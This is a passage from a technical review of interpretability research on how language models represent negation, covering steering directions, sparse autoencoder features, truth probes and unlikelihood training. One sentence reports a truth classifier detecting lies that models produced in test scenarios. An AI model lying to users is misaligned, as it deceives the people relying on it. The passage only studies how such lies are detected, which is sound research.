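The researchers tried strengths of 2, 4 and 6, applying the push to the whole sentence. Even the weakest push was twice the average change that a real "not" makes, so the experiments may show the direction doing more than it does in ordinary use. The results could also vary greatly with strength. In layer 4 of Gemma 3 4B, the English direction added negation to 9 per cent of English sentences at strength 2, 97 per cent at strength 4 and 67 per cent at strength 6.

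An altered translation counted as a flip only if it met four conditions:

- It had the intended polarity, which a program checked by looking for negation words.
- It was in the language that the prompt asked for.
- It was not too short, too long or repetitive.
- It kept the content, which the program checked by comparing it with the model's normal translation of the sentence with the opposite polarity.

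The researchers also left out any sentence whose polarity the model got wrong without the intervention. Human checkers agreed with the program on 96.5 per cent of 800 altered translations from Gemma 3 4B. The program had missed 27 flips and wrongly counted one, so for this model the flip rates on short sentences are, if anything, slightly too low.

The table shows how often each direction worked on new sentences in its own language. The "added" columns give the percentage of affirmative sentences that became negated, and the "removed" columns give the percentage of negated sentences that became affirmative.

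| Model | Added: English | Added: Vietnamese | Added: French | Added: Chinese | Removed: English | Removed: Vietnamese | Removed: French | Removed: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 86.9 | 65.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.0 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 99.0 | 88.0 | 95.9 | 94.0 | 97.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.0 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
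| Qwen3 4B | 90.9 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 97.0 | 92.7 | 95.9 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 98.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 74.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 |

Random directions of the same length almost never worked. Their median success rate for adding negation was zero in every model and language, and their highest median for removing it was 8 per cent. A strong disturbance can evidently make a model drop a "not" occasionally, but it doesn't make the model insert one. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain the results in the table.

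A stricter control would compute a direction in the same way for another added word, such as "often". If steering with that direction put "often" into translations equally reliably, steering negation would be one case of a general ability to insert a word's meaning. That is a serious possibility because Kletz and colleagues' classifiers detected "house" about as well as "not".

### From one language to another

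The English direction also worked on the other languages. Across the six models and four languages, it added negation in 48 to 100 per cent of cases and removed it in 77 to 99 per cent. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, its lowest rate outside English was 88 per cent.

French gave the weakest directions. They added negation to only 45 to 81 per cent of Vietnamese sentences, and in Llama the French direction removed it from only 43 per cent of English sentences. Word order may be part of the reason, because the models process text from left to right and the researchers took their vectors at the verb. In "ne taille pas" ("does not prune"), the vector at "taille" can reflect "ne" but not "pas", which comes later. "Ne" is a less reliable sign of negation than "pas", because "ne … que" means "only".

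In the main experiments, the models translated English into Vietnamese and the other three languages into English. When the models translated English into French or Chinese instead, the negation directions barely changed, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 or higher. The direction therefore seems to reflect how a model processes the source sentence more than how it prepares the translation.

Directions from different source languages were less alike, with cosine similarities from 0.48 to 0.82 and averages of 0.64 to 0.68 depending on the model. The random directions never had a similarity above 0.06 with the negation directions. Squaring the averages suggests that a direction from one language accounts for a bit less than half of the squared length of a direction from another. The rest could come from each language's grammar or from the different sentences in each set.

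The Gemma figures had to be corrected first because, in Gemma 3 12B, one of the thousands of numbers in each vector made up 84 to 93 per cent of the direction's squared length. The average similarity between languages was 0.965 with that number included and 0.673 without it. Removing it changed the flip rates by only half a point on average, so it had almost nothing to do with negation. The same problem may have inflated the similarity of 0.853 that Yoon and colleagues report for this model's response to English questions, unless they corrected for it. It would not affect their finding that removing the direction restores the original answer.

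Nguyen and colleagues then applied the English direction to four languages they had not used before: Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. In the three models they tested (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), the direction added negation in at least 85.6 per cent of cases and removed it in at least 88.0 per cent.

They also tried 216 longer sentences from FLORES-200, a standard translation benchmark. A typical one says that a man named Schneider testified by video link from an air force base. Gemma and Qwen still added negation in at least 84 per cent of cases and removed it in at least 97 per cent. Llama did worse, particularly in Vietnamese, where it added negation in 58 per cent of cases and removed it in 65 per cent. Another language model judged these translations and overcounted the successes. Among 1,728 of Gemma's outputs, it counted 106 flips that people rejected and missed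 only 3 that they accepted, so Gemma's rates here are probably about 6 points too high.

### One feature for "not", "không" and "pas"

Earlier evidence for a shared representation of negation was weak. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that respond to the same grammatical concept in many languages. For concepts such as number and gender, up to half of the most important features were the same across languages. The overlap was usually similar in the two models studied, but negation was one of the exceptions. Nguyen and colleagues describe the negation features as only weakly shared. Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether features for tense, gender and number could change a translation, but did not test this for negation.

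Nguyen and colleagues looked for features that were more active on negated English sentences than on affirmative ones, then tested the best candidates one at a time. Most had little effect on polarity, but in each of three models they found one that controlled it well. The table uses the same format as the previous one.

| Model and feature | Added: English | Added: Vietnamese | Added: French | Added: Chinese | Removed: English | Removed: Vietnamese | Removed: French | Removed: Chinese |
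|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 4 | 96.0 | 91.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, layer 10 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 83.8 | 72.0 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 57.1 | 92.0 | 82.3 |

Testing each feature's effect was necessary because a feature can be active in many languages without doing much. In an earlier study, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Recurrence Is Not Enough*, 2026) looked for features that start a translation. In each of two Gemma models, 22 features were active in all four language combinations they examined, but only one had a large and consistent effect on translation quality.

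The three negation features are active on different parts of a sentence. Gemma's is active on the negation word itself. In the sentences used to compute the directions, it was active on "not" or "cannot" in all 150 negated English sentences, on "không" in all 150 Vietnamese ones and on "pas" in all 150 French ones. It was also active on the Chinese word for "very" in 41 affirmative sentences. That word often stands where "不" would go, so the feature may partly track position. Llama's feature is mostly active on words after the negation word, and Qwen's on both the negation word and the words after it. Llama's feature was seldom active in Vietnamese, where it also had the least control.

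Gemma's feature gives "not", "không" and "pas" a common representation, but these words are translations of each other, and a multilingual model might represent "house" and "maison" in a similar way. The feature is abstract in that it isn't specific to one language, but it could still just detect a small set of words.

Successful steering with one feature also doesn't show that the model uses that feature as a unit. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, autoencoders with partly random components edited behaviour about as well as ordinary ones. The same contrast between negated and affirmative sentences determined both the negation direction and the choice of Gemma's feature, so the two results are not independent.

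### "Unwilling" and "rarely"

The models also sometimes translated Chinese sentences with "不" into English without using "not", writing "unclear", "unwilling" or "dissatisfied" instead. The polarity checker looked for separate negation words, so it treated these translations as affirmative and excluded them from the flip rates.

Nguyen and colleagues examined the excluded cases by hand and found 44 with an antonym or a negative prefix. Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them (68.2 per cent). For example, "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion" became "We want to participate in the discussion", and a sentence about coworkers who rarely order takeout changed to say that they often do. Subtraction reversed the meaning in 19 of 22 cases from the Gemma and Llama models, but only 11 of 22 from the two Qwen models.

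This rules out the simplest explanation of the main results, that subtracting the direction only makes the word "not" less probable in the output. There was no "not" to remove, and the model had to produce a different adjective or verb.

The experiment is less informative about how models read words such as "unwilling". The Chinese sentences all contained an explicit "不", and the researchers changed the vectors of the Chinese text before the model had chosen any English words, so subtracting the direction could simply have cancelled the effect of "不". Testing whether a model represents "unwilling" itself as negated would require putting the word in the source sentence and then subtracting the direction. The researchers leave prefixes such as "un-" and indirect negations such as "fail" and "lack" for later work.

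The reversals also don't show that the direction means "the opposite of". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B names the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. It found neurons for the language, the concept and the scale on which the two words differ, but no single neuron for oppositeness. A shared direction for opposites may still exist, because a direction need not correspond to a single neuron.

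### Invented words

In a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Tariq and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to test several kinds of negation in Gemma 2 27B, which is larger and older than the Gemma models above. Their test sentences contained invented words. If a prompt says that no blicket is a dax, for instance, the model can't have learned anything about blickets in training, so any effect of "no" on its answer has to come from the sentence itself.

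In one study, a small set of features in layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing these features could invert the model's logical conclusions. This extends the evidence beyond translations of "not" to a verb that contains no negation word and a prefix. Switching off features in earlier layers weakened the later representations by about 40 per cent, so the earlier features contribute to them but don't account for most of their strength.

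Tariq and colleagues concluded from GPT-2 Small's near-chance score on artificial logic tasks that the model relies on which words occur instead of encoding logical relations. The score doesn't establish this, because the model may represent negation and still be unable to do the task, as with xNot360. The comparison with Gemma 2 27B also can't show which difference between the models matters, because Gemma is about 200 times larger and had much more training.

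### Finding the cue and finding its scope

To use a negation, a model also has to identify what it applies to. "I didn't leave because I was tired" can mean that the speaker stayed, or that the speaker left for another reason. Most of the steering experiments avoid this problem because the researchers chose what to negate. The short sentences had only one clause, and in the longer ones the researchers marked the main clause and changed only the vectors there.

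Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested cue and scope separately. They gave GPT-J and Qwen3 4B ten solved examples of a task, without instructions, followed by a new sentence from a collection of online reviews. One task was to copy the negation cue, and the others were to identify its scope in various formats. The table shows the percentage of correct answers alongside the score of a simple rule. The rule is to always answer "not" for the cue and to treat everything from the cue to the end of the sentence as the scope.

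| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the cue | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy the words in the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| Label each word 1 or 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Yanaka and Yamamoto then tried to compress each task into a vector. In one method, they averaged the outputs of each of the ten attention heads that contributed most to the task, summed the averages, and added the result to the model's vectors on a new prompt with no examples. In another, they copied the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with examples into a prompt without them. If the model then did the task, the vector contained enough information to replace the examples. They tested this only on sentences that the model had got right with the examples. The vectors for finding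 the cue worked in up to about 90 per cent of cases in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen, while those for finding the scope worked in 0 to 50 per cent.

The vector may succeed on the cue just by making "not" more probable. Neither model beat the rule of always answering "not", so both may have learned little more than to give that answer. If so, such a vector would do well on the sentences that remained in the test. Comparing the vector's success on "not" with its success on "no" and "n't" would settle this.

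The scope tasks were also harder for a reason unrelated to negation: most required an answer of several words. But the vectors had little effect even when the answer was only the last word of the scope. A model might still use scope correctly when it translates or answers a question, because identifying the scope on request is a different skill. The safest conclusion is that nobody has yet extracted a vector for scope that works nearly as well as the vectors for polarity.

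### Polarity without truth

A translator can preserve negation without knowing whether a sentence is true. "The capital of Spain is not Madrid" is false and "The capital of Spain is not Paris" is true, but a French translation of either needs "ne" and "pas". A direction that controls polarity in translation should therefore affect both sentences in the same way. In the four-statement design from the first section, such a direction separates affirmative statements from negated ones, with true and false statements on both sides.

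The models' behaviour also suggests that marking negation and applying it to a fact are different skills. On the FLORES sentences, all six models preserved negation in at least 97 per cent of translations from English and at least 93 per cent into English. Yet Yoon and colleagues found that one of the six, Gemma 3 12B, repeated its original answer to about half of their negated questions. A model could not translate "not" so well without a reliable mark of negation, so the mistakes in question answering must arise at least partly from how the model uses that mark.

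*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* used distributed alignment search to find two subspaces in Qwen3 8B, one for the polarity of a claim and one for whether that polarity agrees with the polarity of a premise. Swapping values in the first subspace had the predicted effect in 88 per cent of cases at the end of the claim, but in only 13 per cent just before the model answered. Swapping values in the agreement subspace worked in more than 99 per cent of cases at both points. The model apparently starts with the polarity of each sentence and ends with the result of comparing them.

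That comparison also holds across different wordings of negation. The researchers learned the agreement subspace only from sentences with "did not", but it still worked in at least 98 per cent of cases when they replaced "did not" with "never", "failed to" or "it is not the case that". However, the subspace could equally represent the model's decision to answer "true" or "false". Both agreement and that decision would be relative to the premise, not to any stored fact.

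Researchers could test the connection between polarity and stored facts more directly by adding the negation direction to the model's representations of "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and "The capital of Spain is Paris", then asking the model whether each statement is true. If the direction only marks polarity, the answers might not change. If the model uses that mark to compute truth, the first answer should change from true to false and the second from false to true. In that case, the two sentences should also swap positions along any truth direction in the later layers.

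## True or false, affirmed or negated: does the model register falsehood?

"Paris is not the capital of France" and "Lyon is the capital of France" are both false, though they name different cities and only the first is negated. If a model registers the falsehood of negated claims, its internal vectors for these two sentences should share something that its vectors for true sentences lack. A detector that relied only on familiar word pairings would classify the first sentence as true, because it pairs Paris with France.

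In 2023, B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained classifiers on the internal vectors of true and false affirmative statements and found that the classifiers did not work on negated ones. One explanation is that language models store only the pairings. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed another in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In the models they studied, true and false statements separate along two directions, and a classifier trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two that doesn't work for negated statements.

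### The sum and difference of two directions

Take many facts, write each in all four forms, and average the internal vectors of each group at one layer. The difference between the true and false averages gives one direction for affirmative sentences and one for negated sentences:

$$t_A = \bar h_{\text{aff, true}} - \bar h_{\text{aff, false}} \qquad t_N = \bar h_{\text{neg, true}} - \bar h_{\text{neg, false}}$$

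Each subtraction compares sentences of the same polarity, so anything the model adds merely to mark a sentence as negated cancels out.

If $t_N$ points the same way as $t_A$, the model arranges sentences by truth. If it points exactly the opposite way, the model arranges them by whether they match the stored fact, because the true negated sentences are the ones with the wrong city. Most real cases lie in between, and the two-direction account describes them with

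$$t_G = \tfrac12 (t_A + t_N) \qquad t_P = \tfrac12 (t_A - t_N)$$

Here $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ points towards true affirmative sentences and false negated ones. Both kinds of sentence pair Paris with France, so $t_P$ in effect indicates whether a sentence matches the stored fact.

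An invented example with two-number vectors shows how a classifier can go wrong. The scores are each vector's dot products with $t_A$ and $t_G$, and a positive score means "true".

| Statement | Truth | Vector | Score along $t_A$ | Score along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | true | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |
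| Paris is not the capital of France | false | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |

The vectors give $t_A$ = (4, 6) and $t_N$ = (4, −6), so $t_G$ = (4, 0) and $t_P$ = (0, 6). A classifier that learned $t_A$ from the affirmative sentences gets both negated sentences wrong. But the first number in each of the four sentences' vectors is enough to tell whether that sentence is true.

How well $t_A$ works on negated sentences depends on which of the two components is longer, since

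$$t_A \cdot t_N = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

In the example this is 16 − 36 = −20, and the negative sign means that the classifier reverses. If $t_G$ were the longer of the two vectors, the same classifier would work on both polarities. A reversal therefore shows that the stored fact is recorded more strongly than truth at that layer. Truth may still be recorded there, because $t_G$ is zero only if $t_N$ is exactly opposite to $t_A$.

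That would happen if the model did nothing more than add a fixed vector $n$ for "not" to whatever it had computed for the affirmative sentence:

$$t_N = (h_{\text{Lyon}} + n) - (h_{\text{Paris}} + n) = -t_A$$

So a general truth direction that also works on new facts is good evidence that the network has combined the cue with the fact. A probe that detects "not" is weaker evidence, because it would also succeed on the purely additive model.

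However, a direction can separate true from false statements without amounting to a concept of truth. People mostly write true sentences, so $t_G$ could partly reflect how likely a sentence is to appear in accurate writing. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way this could happen. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended to occur with true statements and false ones with false ones. Distinguishing the two helped the model predict what came next, and it developed a subspace that separated them. A model trained on ordinary text might learn to group "Paris is not the capital of France" with other errors for the same reason, though it would still have to work out that the sentence is false.

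### What the models' vectors show

*Truth is Universal* reports both directions in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B, and the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that uses the general direction and accounts for polarity, and trained it on simple affirmative and negated statements. It told true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. They also tested it on 52 scenarios in which the model itself produced lies after some preliminary context, and it detected about 95 per cent of them, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression.

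This goes well beyond detecting word pairings, but it does not show what $t_G$ consists of. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether it might be a combination of narrower features that might stop occurring together on unfamiliar text such as French. Bürger agreed that he and his colleagues could not rule this out. He pointed out that the direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation, although they had learned it from simple statements that all ended in a full stop.

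A 2026 study of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, found a truth direction using almost no labels. The researcher took pairs of sentences that differed in whether they were true, subtracted one sentence's internal vector at the last token from the other's, and found the direction that accounted for most of these differences. The method uses labels for which sentence in each pair is true only at the end, to decide which way the direction points.

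The study rates a direction by its AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The direction scored 0.938 on a hand-picked set of well-known facts and 0.795 on CounterFact, a larger collection of facts from a database, with the best CounterFact result at layer 16 of 28. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it scored 0.656. The lower scores may be partly because the model hasn't learned many of the facts. It completed only 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly. As with Kim and colleagues' questions, a fair four-way test has to check the affirmative version first.

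The controls were fairly thorough. The researcher tested the directions on held-out pairs, compared the results with those from randomly swapped labels, and tried seven times to find a richer structure than a single line. Adding dimensions or following the signal through all the layers improved the AUC by at most 0.02.

That result can be reconciled with the two-direction account because the CounterFact statements are affirmative. In affirmative sentences, truth and agreement with the stored fact always go together, so $t_G$ and $t_P$ merge into the single direction $t_A$. Affirmative statements alone therefore can't show whether that direction would classify "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

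The study's polarity result fits the two-direction account well. Its method also found a polarity direction without using information about which sentences were negated, and this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the one Bürger and colleagues had found using labels. This is possible because, by the definitions above, when a collection contains both polarities, some of the differences lie along $t_G + t_P$ and others along $t_G - t_P$. If the two kinds of difference are equally common and equally long, $t_G$ and $t_P$ are the two directions that account for most of the differences.

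The same work also found that, in Qwen, the truth directions for affirmative statements about continents and about languages pointed opposite ways. Comparing affirmative sentences on one topic with negated sentences on another could therefore show a reversal that negation didn't cause. The four-way design avoids this because it uses the same facts in both polarities.

The researcher also compared how attention and MLP layers affect the truth signal. At the layer where the signal peaked in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attention output separated true from false better than the MLP output, with AUCs of 0.845 and 0.734. Over the next three layers, the AUC in the residual stream fell to 0.712. It was 0.815 when the MLP layers were switched off over that span, and 0.708 when attention was switched off instead. The MLP layers evidently obscure the truth signal as processing shifts toward predicting the next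 word. A probe that reads only the last layer may therefore miss a signal that was clearer in the middle of the network.

### "Is the answer incorrect?"

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, moved the negation from the claim to the question about it. They gave a model a question and a proposed answer, then asked for a yes or no reply to either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" The proposed answer is the same in both cases, so a consistent model should say "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other.

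In the main experiments, four assistant models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged their own answers to school mathematics, science, general knowledge and trivia questions. The researchers took the last layer's vector just before the model replied and subtracted the average vector for wrong answers from the average for right ones, much as in the definition of $t_A$. They used only the "correct" version of the question for this. They call the resulting predictor the readout.

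The readout worked much less well once the question contained "incorrect". Jang and colleagues suspected that the vector mixes the model's opinion of the answer with information about how to express it. To separate them, they compared vectors for the same input under different instructions and found a small set of directions, usually about eight, along which the instructions changed them. If the columns of $E$ are these directions and $w$ is the readout, then

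$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^{\top})\,w$$

is the readout with its components along those directions removed. Finding $E$ required no labels, although the readout itself did. The negated examples used to find it came from two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a response is safe. The correction had therefore never encountered the question that it had to repair.

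The table gives each model's AUCs on trivia questions and the average over 14 combinations of model and dataset. The verdict is the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", scored by what the word means as an answer to the question.

| Model | Verdict, "correct" | Verdict, "incorrect" | Readout, "correct" | Readout, "incorrect" | Isolated, "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.842 | 0.726 | 0.841 |
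| Mistral 7B | 0.829 | 0.707 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.838 | 0.432 | 0.840 | 0.684 | 0.835 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.174 | 0.829 |
| Average of 14 | 0.788 | 0.665 | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The larger Qwen model handled "incorrect" almost perfectly, but its readout nearly reversed. By the last layer, the direction that seemed to represent correct answers was largely a direction for saying "Yes". The smaller model's readout worsened less, but its verdicts were less accurate than guessing. Across the 14 combinations, the readout tended to fall further where the model more often answered the negated question correctly. A probe's failure on negated input can therefore be a sign that the model has processed the negation correctly.

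The smaller Qwen gave bad verdicts because it expressed the opposite of its internal judgment, which had not changed. On the MMLU exam questions, its replies to the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of the question were consistent only 29 per cent of the time. Jang and colleagues trained a readout on the model's own verdicts under "correct" and removed the expression directions. When they applied it to the vectors from the "incorrect" question, it predicted those original verdicts with an AUC of 0.924, but scored only 0.162 for the verdicts the model was about to give.

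Question difficulty can't explain the isolated judgment's score on benchmark answers. Models get easy questions right, so a sign of difficulty inside the network would predict whether their own answers are correct without any judgment of those answers. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the benchmarks instead. Under "incorrect", the isolated judgment scored 0.827, while the ordinary readout fell from 0.885 to 0.518.

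In the terms of the four-way test, the isolated judgment records whether the proposed answer is right. The experiment shows that a model can keep this judgment while it processes a negation, and that errors can arise when it combines the two. It doesn't show a general truth direction of the kind Bürger and colleagues describe, because the judgment stays the same when the question changes from "correct" to "incorrect", even though "the answer is correct" and "the answer is incorrect" have opposite truth values.

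The combination seems to happen late in the network. A readout fitted halfway through scored 0.786 with "correct" and 0.783 with "incorrect", while one fitted at nine-tenths of the depth scored 0.813 and 0.632. In questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", by contrast, "not" changes how Gemma retrieves the answer over many layers. The order of the prompt probably explains much of the difference. Jang and colleagues put the proposed answer before the instruction, so "incorrect" can't affect the vectors at the answer. A readout at the answer already scored 0.741.

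### Negation as an operation

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that language models go wrong with negation for a more basic reason. Attention computes a weighted sum, and "not" enters that sum in the same way as "Paris" or "capital". In logic, negation is an operation on a whole claim. Asher and Bhar think that negation in a language model should likewise operate on the representation of a claim, rather than be one more element inside it.

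Asher and Bhar support this with a proof. A rational person's degrees of belief in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. A language model spreads its probability over strings of words, so the claim and its denial share it with every other string. Suppose a model gives "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 0.02 as the next sentence and "Paris is not the capital of France" a probability of 0.0001. The total is 0.0201, and it has to be less than 1 as long as any other sentence has some probability, so the model's probabilities can't match any coherent set of beliefs. Asher and Bhar call the resulting errors strong hallucinations, meaning outputs that are wrong on logical grounds whatever the facts are. They also argue that such errors become more likely as a chain of reasoning gets longer.

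The proof is valid for probabilities over strings, but it is little evidence of whether a model registers falsehood. The missing 0.9799 is the probability of everything else somebody might write next, such as sentences about the weather or the French Revolution, and doesn't measure doubt about Paris. A fairer test is to ask the model whether the claim is true and allow only two replies. Asher and Bhar did something similar with BERT and RoBERTa, asking whether there was, for instance, a red car after a text that said there was or wasn't one. The large versions answered perfectly after some training in question answering, which Asher and Bhar attribute to the models having only two mutually exclusive replies to choose from.

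The description of attention is also incomplete. The weights in the sum depend on the text, so "not" can change how much weight a head gives "Spain", as it does in Gemma. The MLP layers then transform the sum in ways that addition could not. Bürger and colleagues found that $t_G$ is nonzero, whereas it would be zero if a transformer could only add a fixed element for "not".

Asher and Bhar's positive proposal is more useful. They compute a probability for the affirmative claim first and then apply the rule

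$$P(\text{not } \varphi) = 1 - P(\varphi)$$

In their example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at probability 0.8, "Toulouse" at 0.15 and "Marseille" at 0.05. The negated claims then get 0.2, 0.85 and 0.95. These add up to 2, as they should, because the negated claims don't exclude one another and exactly two of the three are true.

The rule also explains why adding a negation direction can't by itself turn true into false. A claim with probability $p$ has log-odds $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are positive when the claim is more likely true than false. Negation replaces $p$ with $1-p$, which changes $s$ to $-s$, but adding a vector shifts every claim's log-odds by the same amount. A shift that lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.8 to the correct 0.2 would also lower "Marseille" from 0.05 to about 0.003, when it should rise to 0.95. If steering with a negation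 direction does reverse a model's judgments of truth, later layers must turn the shift into something like a sign change.

In the experiments, applying the rule outside the models worked better than relying on their own handling of negation. On Asher and Bhar's version of a natural language inference test with three possible labels, Llama 2 7B labelled 43 per cent of sentence pairs correctly, but only 12 per cent of those with a negated first sentence and an affirmative second one. When the researchers used Llama's judgments on affirmative sentences and worked out the negated cases with logical rules, these figures rose to 72 and 67 per cent.

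To achieve this gain, Asher and Bhar had to do part of the work for the model by separating the scope of each negation from the rest of the sentence. In "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping", for example, the negation does not apply to the blue shoes. Without that step, a simpler version of the rules scored 85 instead of 94 per cent on another dataset, even when it started from correct labels for the affirmative cases.

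Their results on negated cloze tests are weaker evidence. BERT-large had repeated its answer after "not" on 30 of 51 prompts and RoBERTa-large on 32, and the new method reduced both figures to zero. But the method reverses the order of the model's five most probable completions, which all but guarantees a different first answer. That answer is the least probable of the five, and it may not make the sentence true. If it is another correct answer to the affirmative prompt, the negated sentence will be false.

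### Does the model use the direction?

Laubrock's base models show that a model may not use the truth information in its vectors. The ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B don't settle whether that model uses its truth direction, because they measured how well the direction could still separate true statements from false ones with a component switched off, not whether the model's output changed.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) tests more directly whether a model uses such directions when it processes factual claims. It searches for several directions at once and checks, by steering or ablation, that each one influences how the model distinguishes true from false. More than one direction has an effect, which suggests that a model probably uses more than a single $t_G$.

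Such tests can show whether a model registers falsehood only if they include negated statements. On "Paris is the capital of France", a push along $t_G$ and a push along $t_P$ should both make a model more inclined to answer "true", so success on that statement could reflect either a judgment of truth or a familiar pairing. On "Paris is not the capital of France", a push along $t_G$ should still favour "true", but a push along $t_P$ would strengthen the match between Paris and France. If later layers combine that match with "not", the model should become more inclined to answer "false".

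The closest causal evidence so far comes from the subspace swaps in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, but those swaps concern whether a claim agrees with a premise, not whether it agrees with stored facts.

Jang and colleagues steered models along their readout at three-quarters of the network's depth. With yes-or-no replies, each unit of steering raised the score of the reply meaning "correct" by 2.39 relative to the other reply, while random directions had almost no effect. The effect was 1.30 when the replies were A for correct and B for incorrect, and 0.46 when the letters were swapped. It kept its sign after the swap, so the direction does more than raise the score of a particular word, though the strength of the effect depended heavily on the form of the reply. At nine-tenths of the depth, the effect with swapped letters changed sign. They did not steer the models on the negated question,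 where steering towards "correct" should make a model say "No".

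## Training models to respond to "not"

Training experiments can test explanations of why a model mishandles "not". For example, if Gemma's response to "not" is too weak, and this is why it answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, then training that strengthens the response should correct the answer without damaging the model's other abilities. The test is rough because training changes many parts of a network at once, and different internal changes can lead to the same answer.

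### Making the original answer unlikely

Kassner and Schütze had taught BERT to judge negated sentences in an artificial language. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, tried to improve BERT-base's handling of negation in ordinary English. They wrote a program that negates sentences from Wikipedia, turning "Humans have a rational soul" into "Humans do not have a rational soul". Then they hid "soul" in the negated sentence and trained BERT to give it a low probability. If $p$ is the probability of the hidden word, the unlikelihood loss is

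$$L = -\log(1-p)$$

which is close to zero when $p$ is small and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

This would make no sense for most sentences in isolation. "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River" could easily be true, so there is no reason to train BERT to avoid "improvements" there. The researchers therefore put the original sentence before the negated one, which makes the hidden word wrong regardless of the facts. In other examples, the second sentence was an exact copy of the first, and a different loss kept BERT's predictions close to what they had been before training.

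They tested the model on original and negated LAMA. The table gives percentages. An error on a negated prompt means BERT's first choice was the correct answer to the original prompt.

| Source of the facts | Original, correct: before | Original, correct: after | Negated, error: before | Negated, error: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 13.5 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Common sense | 15.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
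| Wikidata | 29.1 | 29.3 | 21.4 | 11.9 |
| Births and deaths | 10.2 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

Training reduced the average error rate from 9 to just under 4 per cent, and BERT still recalled as many facts as before. The error rates were low before training partly because BERT-base answers few of the original prompts correctly. On the Wikidata facts, its errors were about 74 per cent as common as its correct answers to the original prompts, and training reduced this to about 41 per cent.

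The training examples stated the relevant fact just before the negated sentence, but the LAMA prompts did not. What BERT learned therefore also affects its stored facts. Training that left out either the preceding sentence or the unlikelihood loss lowered the average error only to about 8 per cent.

The new answers were not always sensible. After "iOS is not developed by", BERT's first choice changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft", but after "Charles Nodier did not die in", it changed from "Paris" to "vain". The loss lowers the probability of one word and does not specify what should replace it. The method also did not work well on BERT-large. The model's errors did not fall at the original learning rate, and a rate ten times higher reduced them somewhat but made the model worse at the original prompts.

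### Does the next sentence still fit?

In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) started from a different explanation, that training data rarely includes examples where adding or removing a "not" makes a text incoherent. They created such examples from pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences, such as "The computer screen stayed blank. It didn't display any images."

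In one of the two training tasks, the model reads both sentences and judges whether the second really follows the first. To make the wrong pairs, a program reverses the polarity of the second sentence, here producing "It displayed some images". The program adds a negation as often as it removes one, so the model can't succeed just by looking for "not". In the other task, the model sees only the first sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation.

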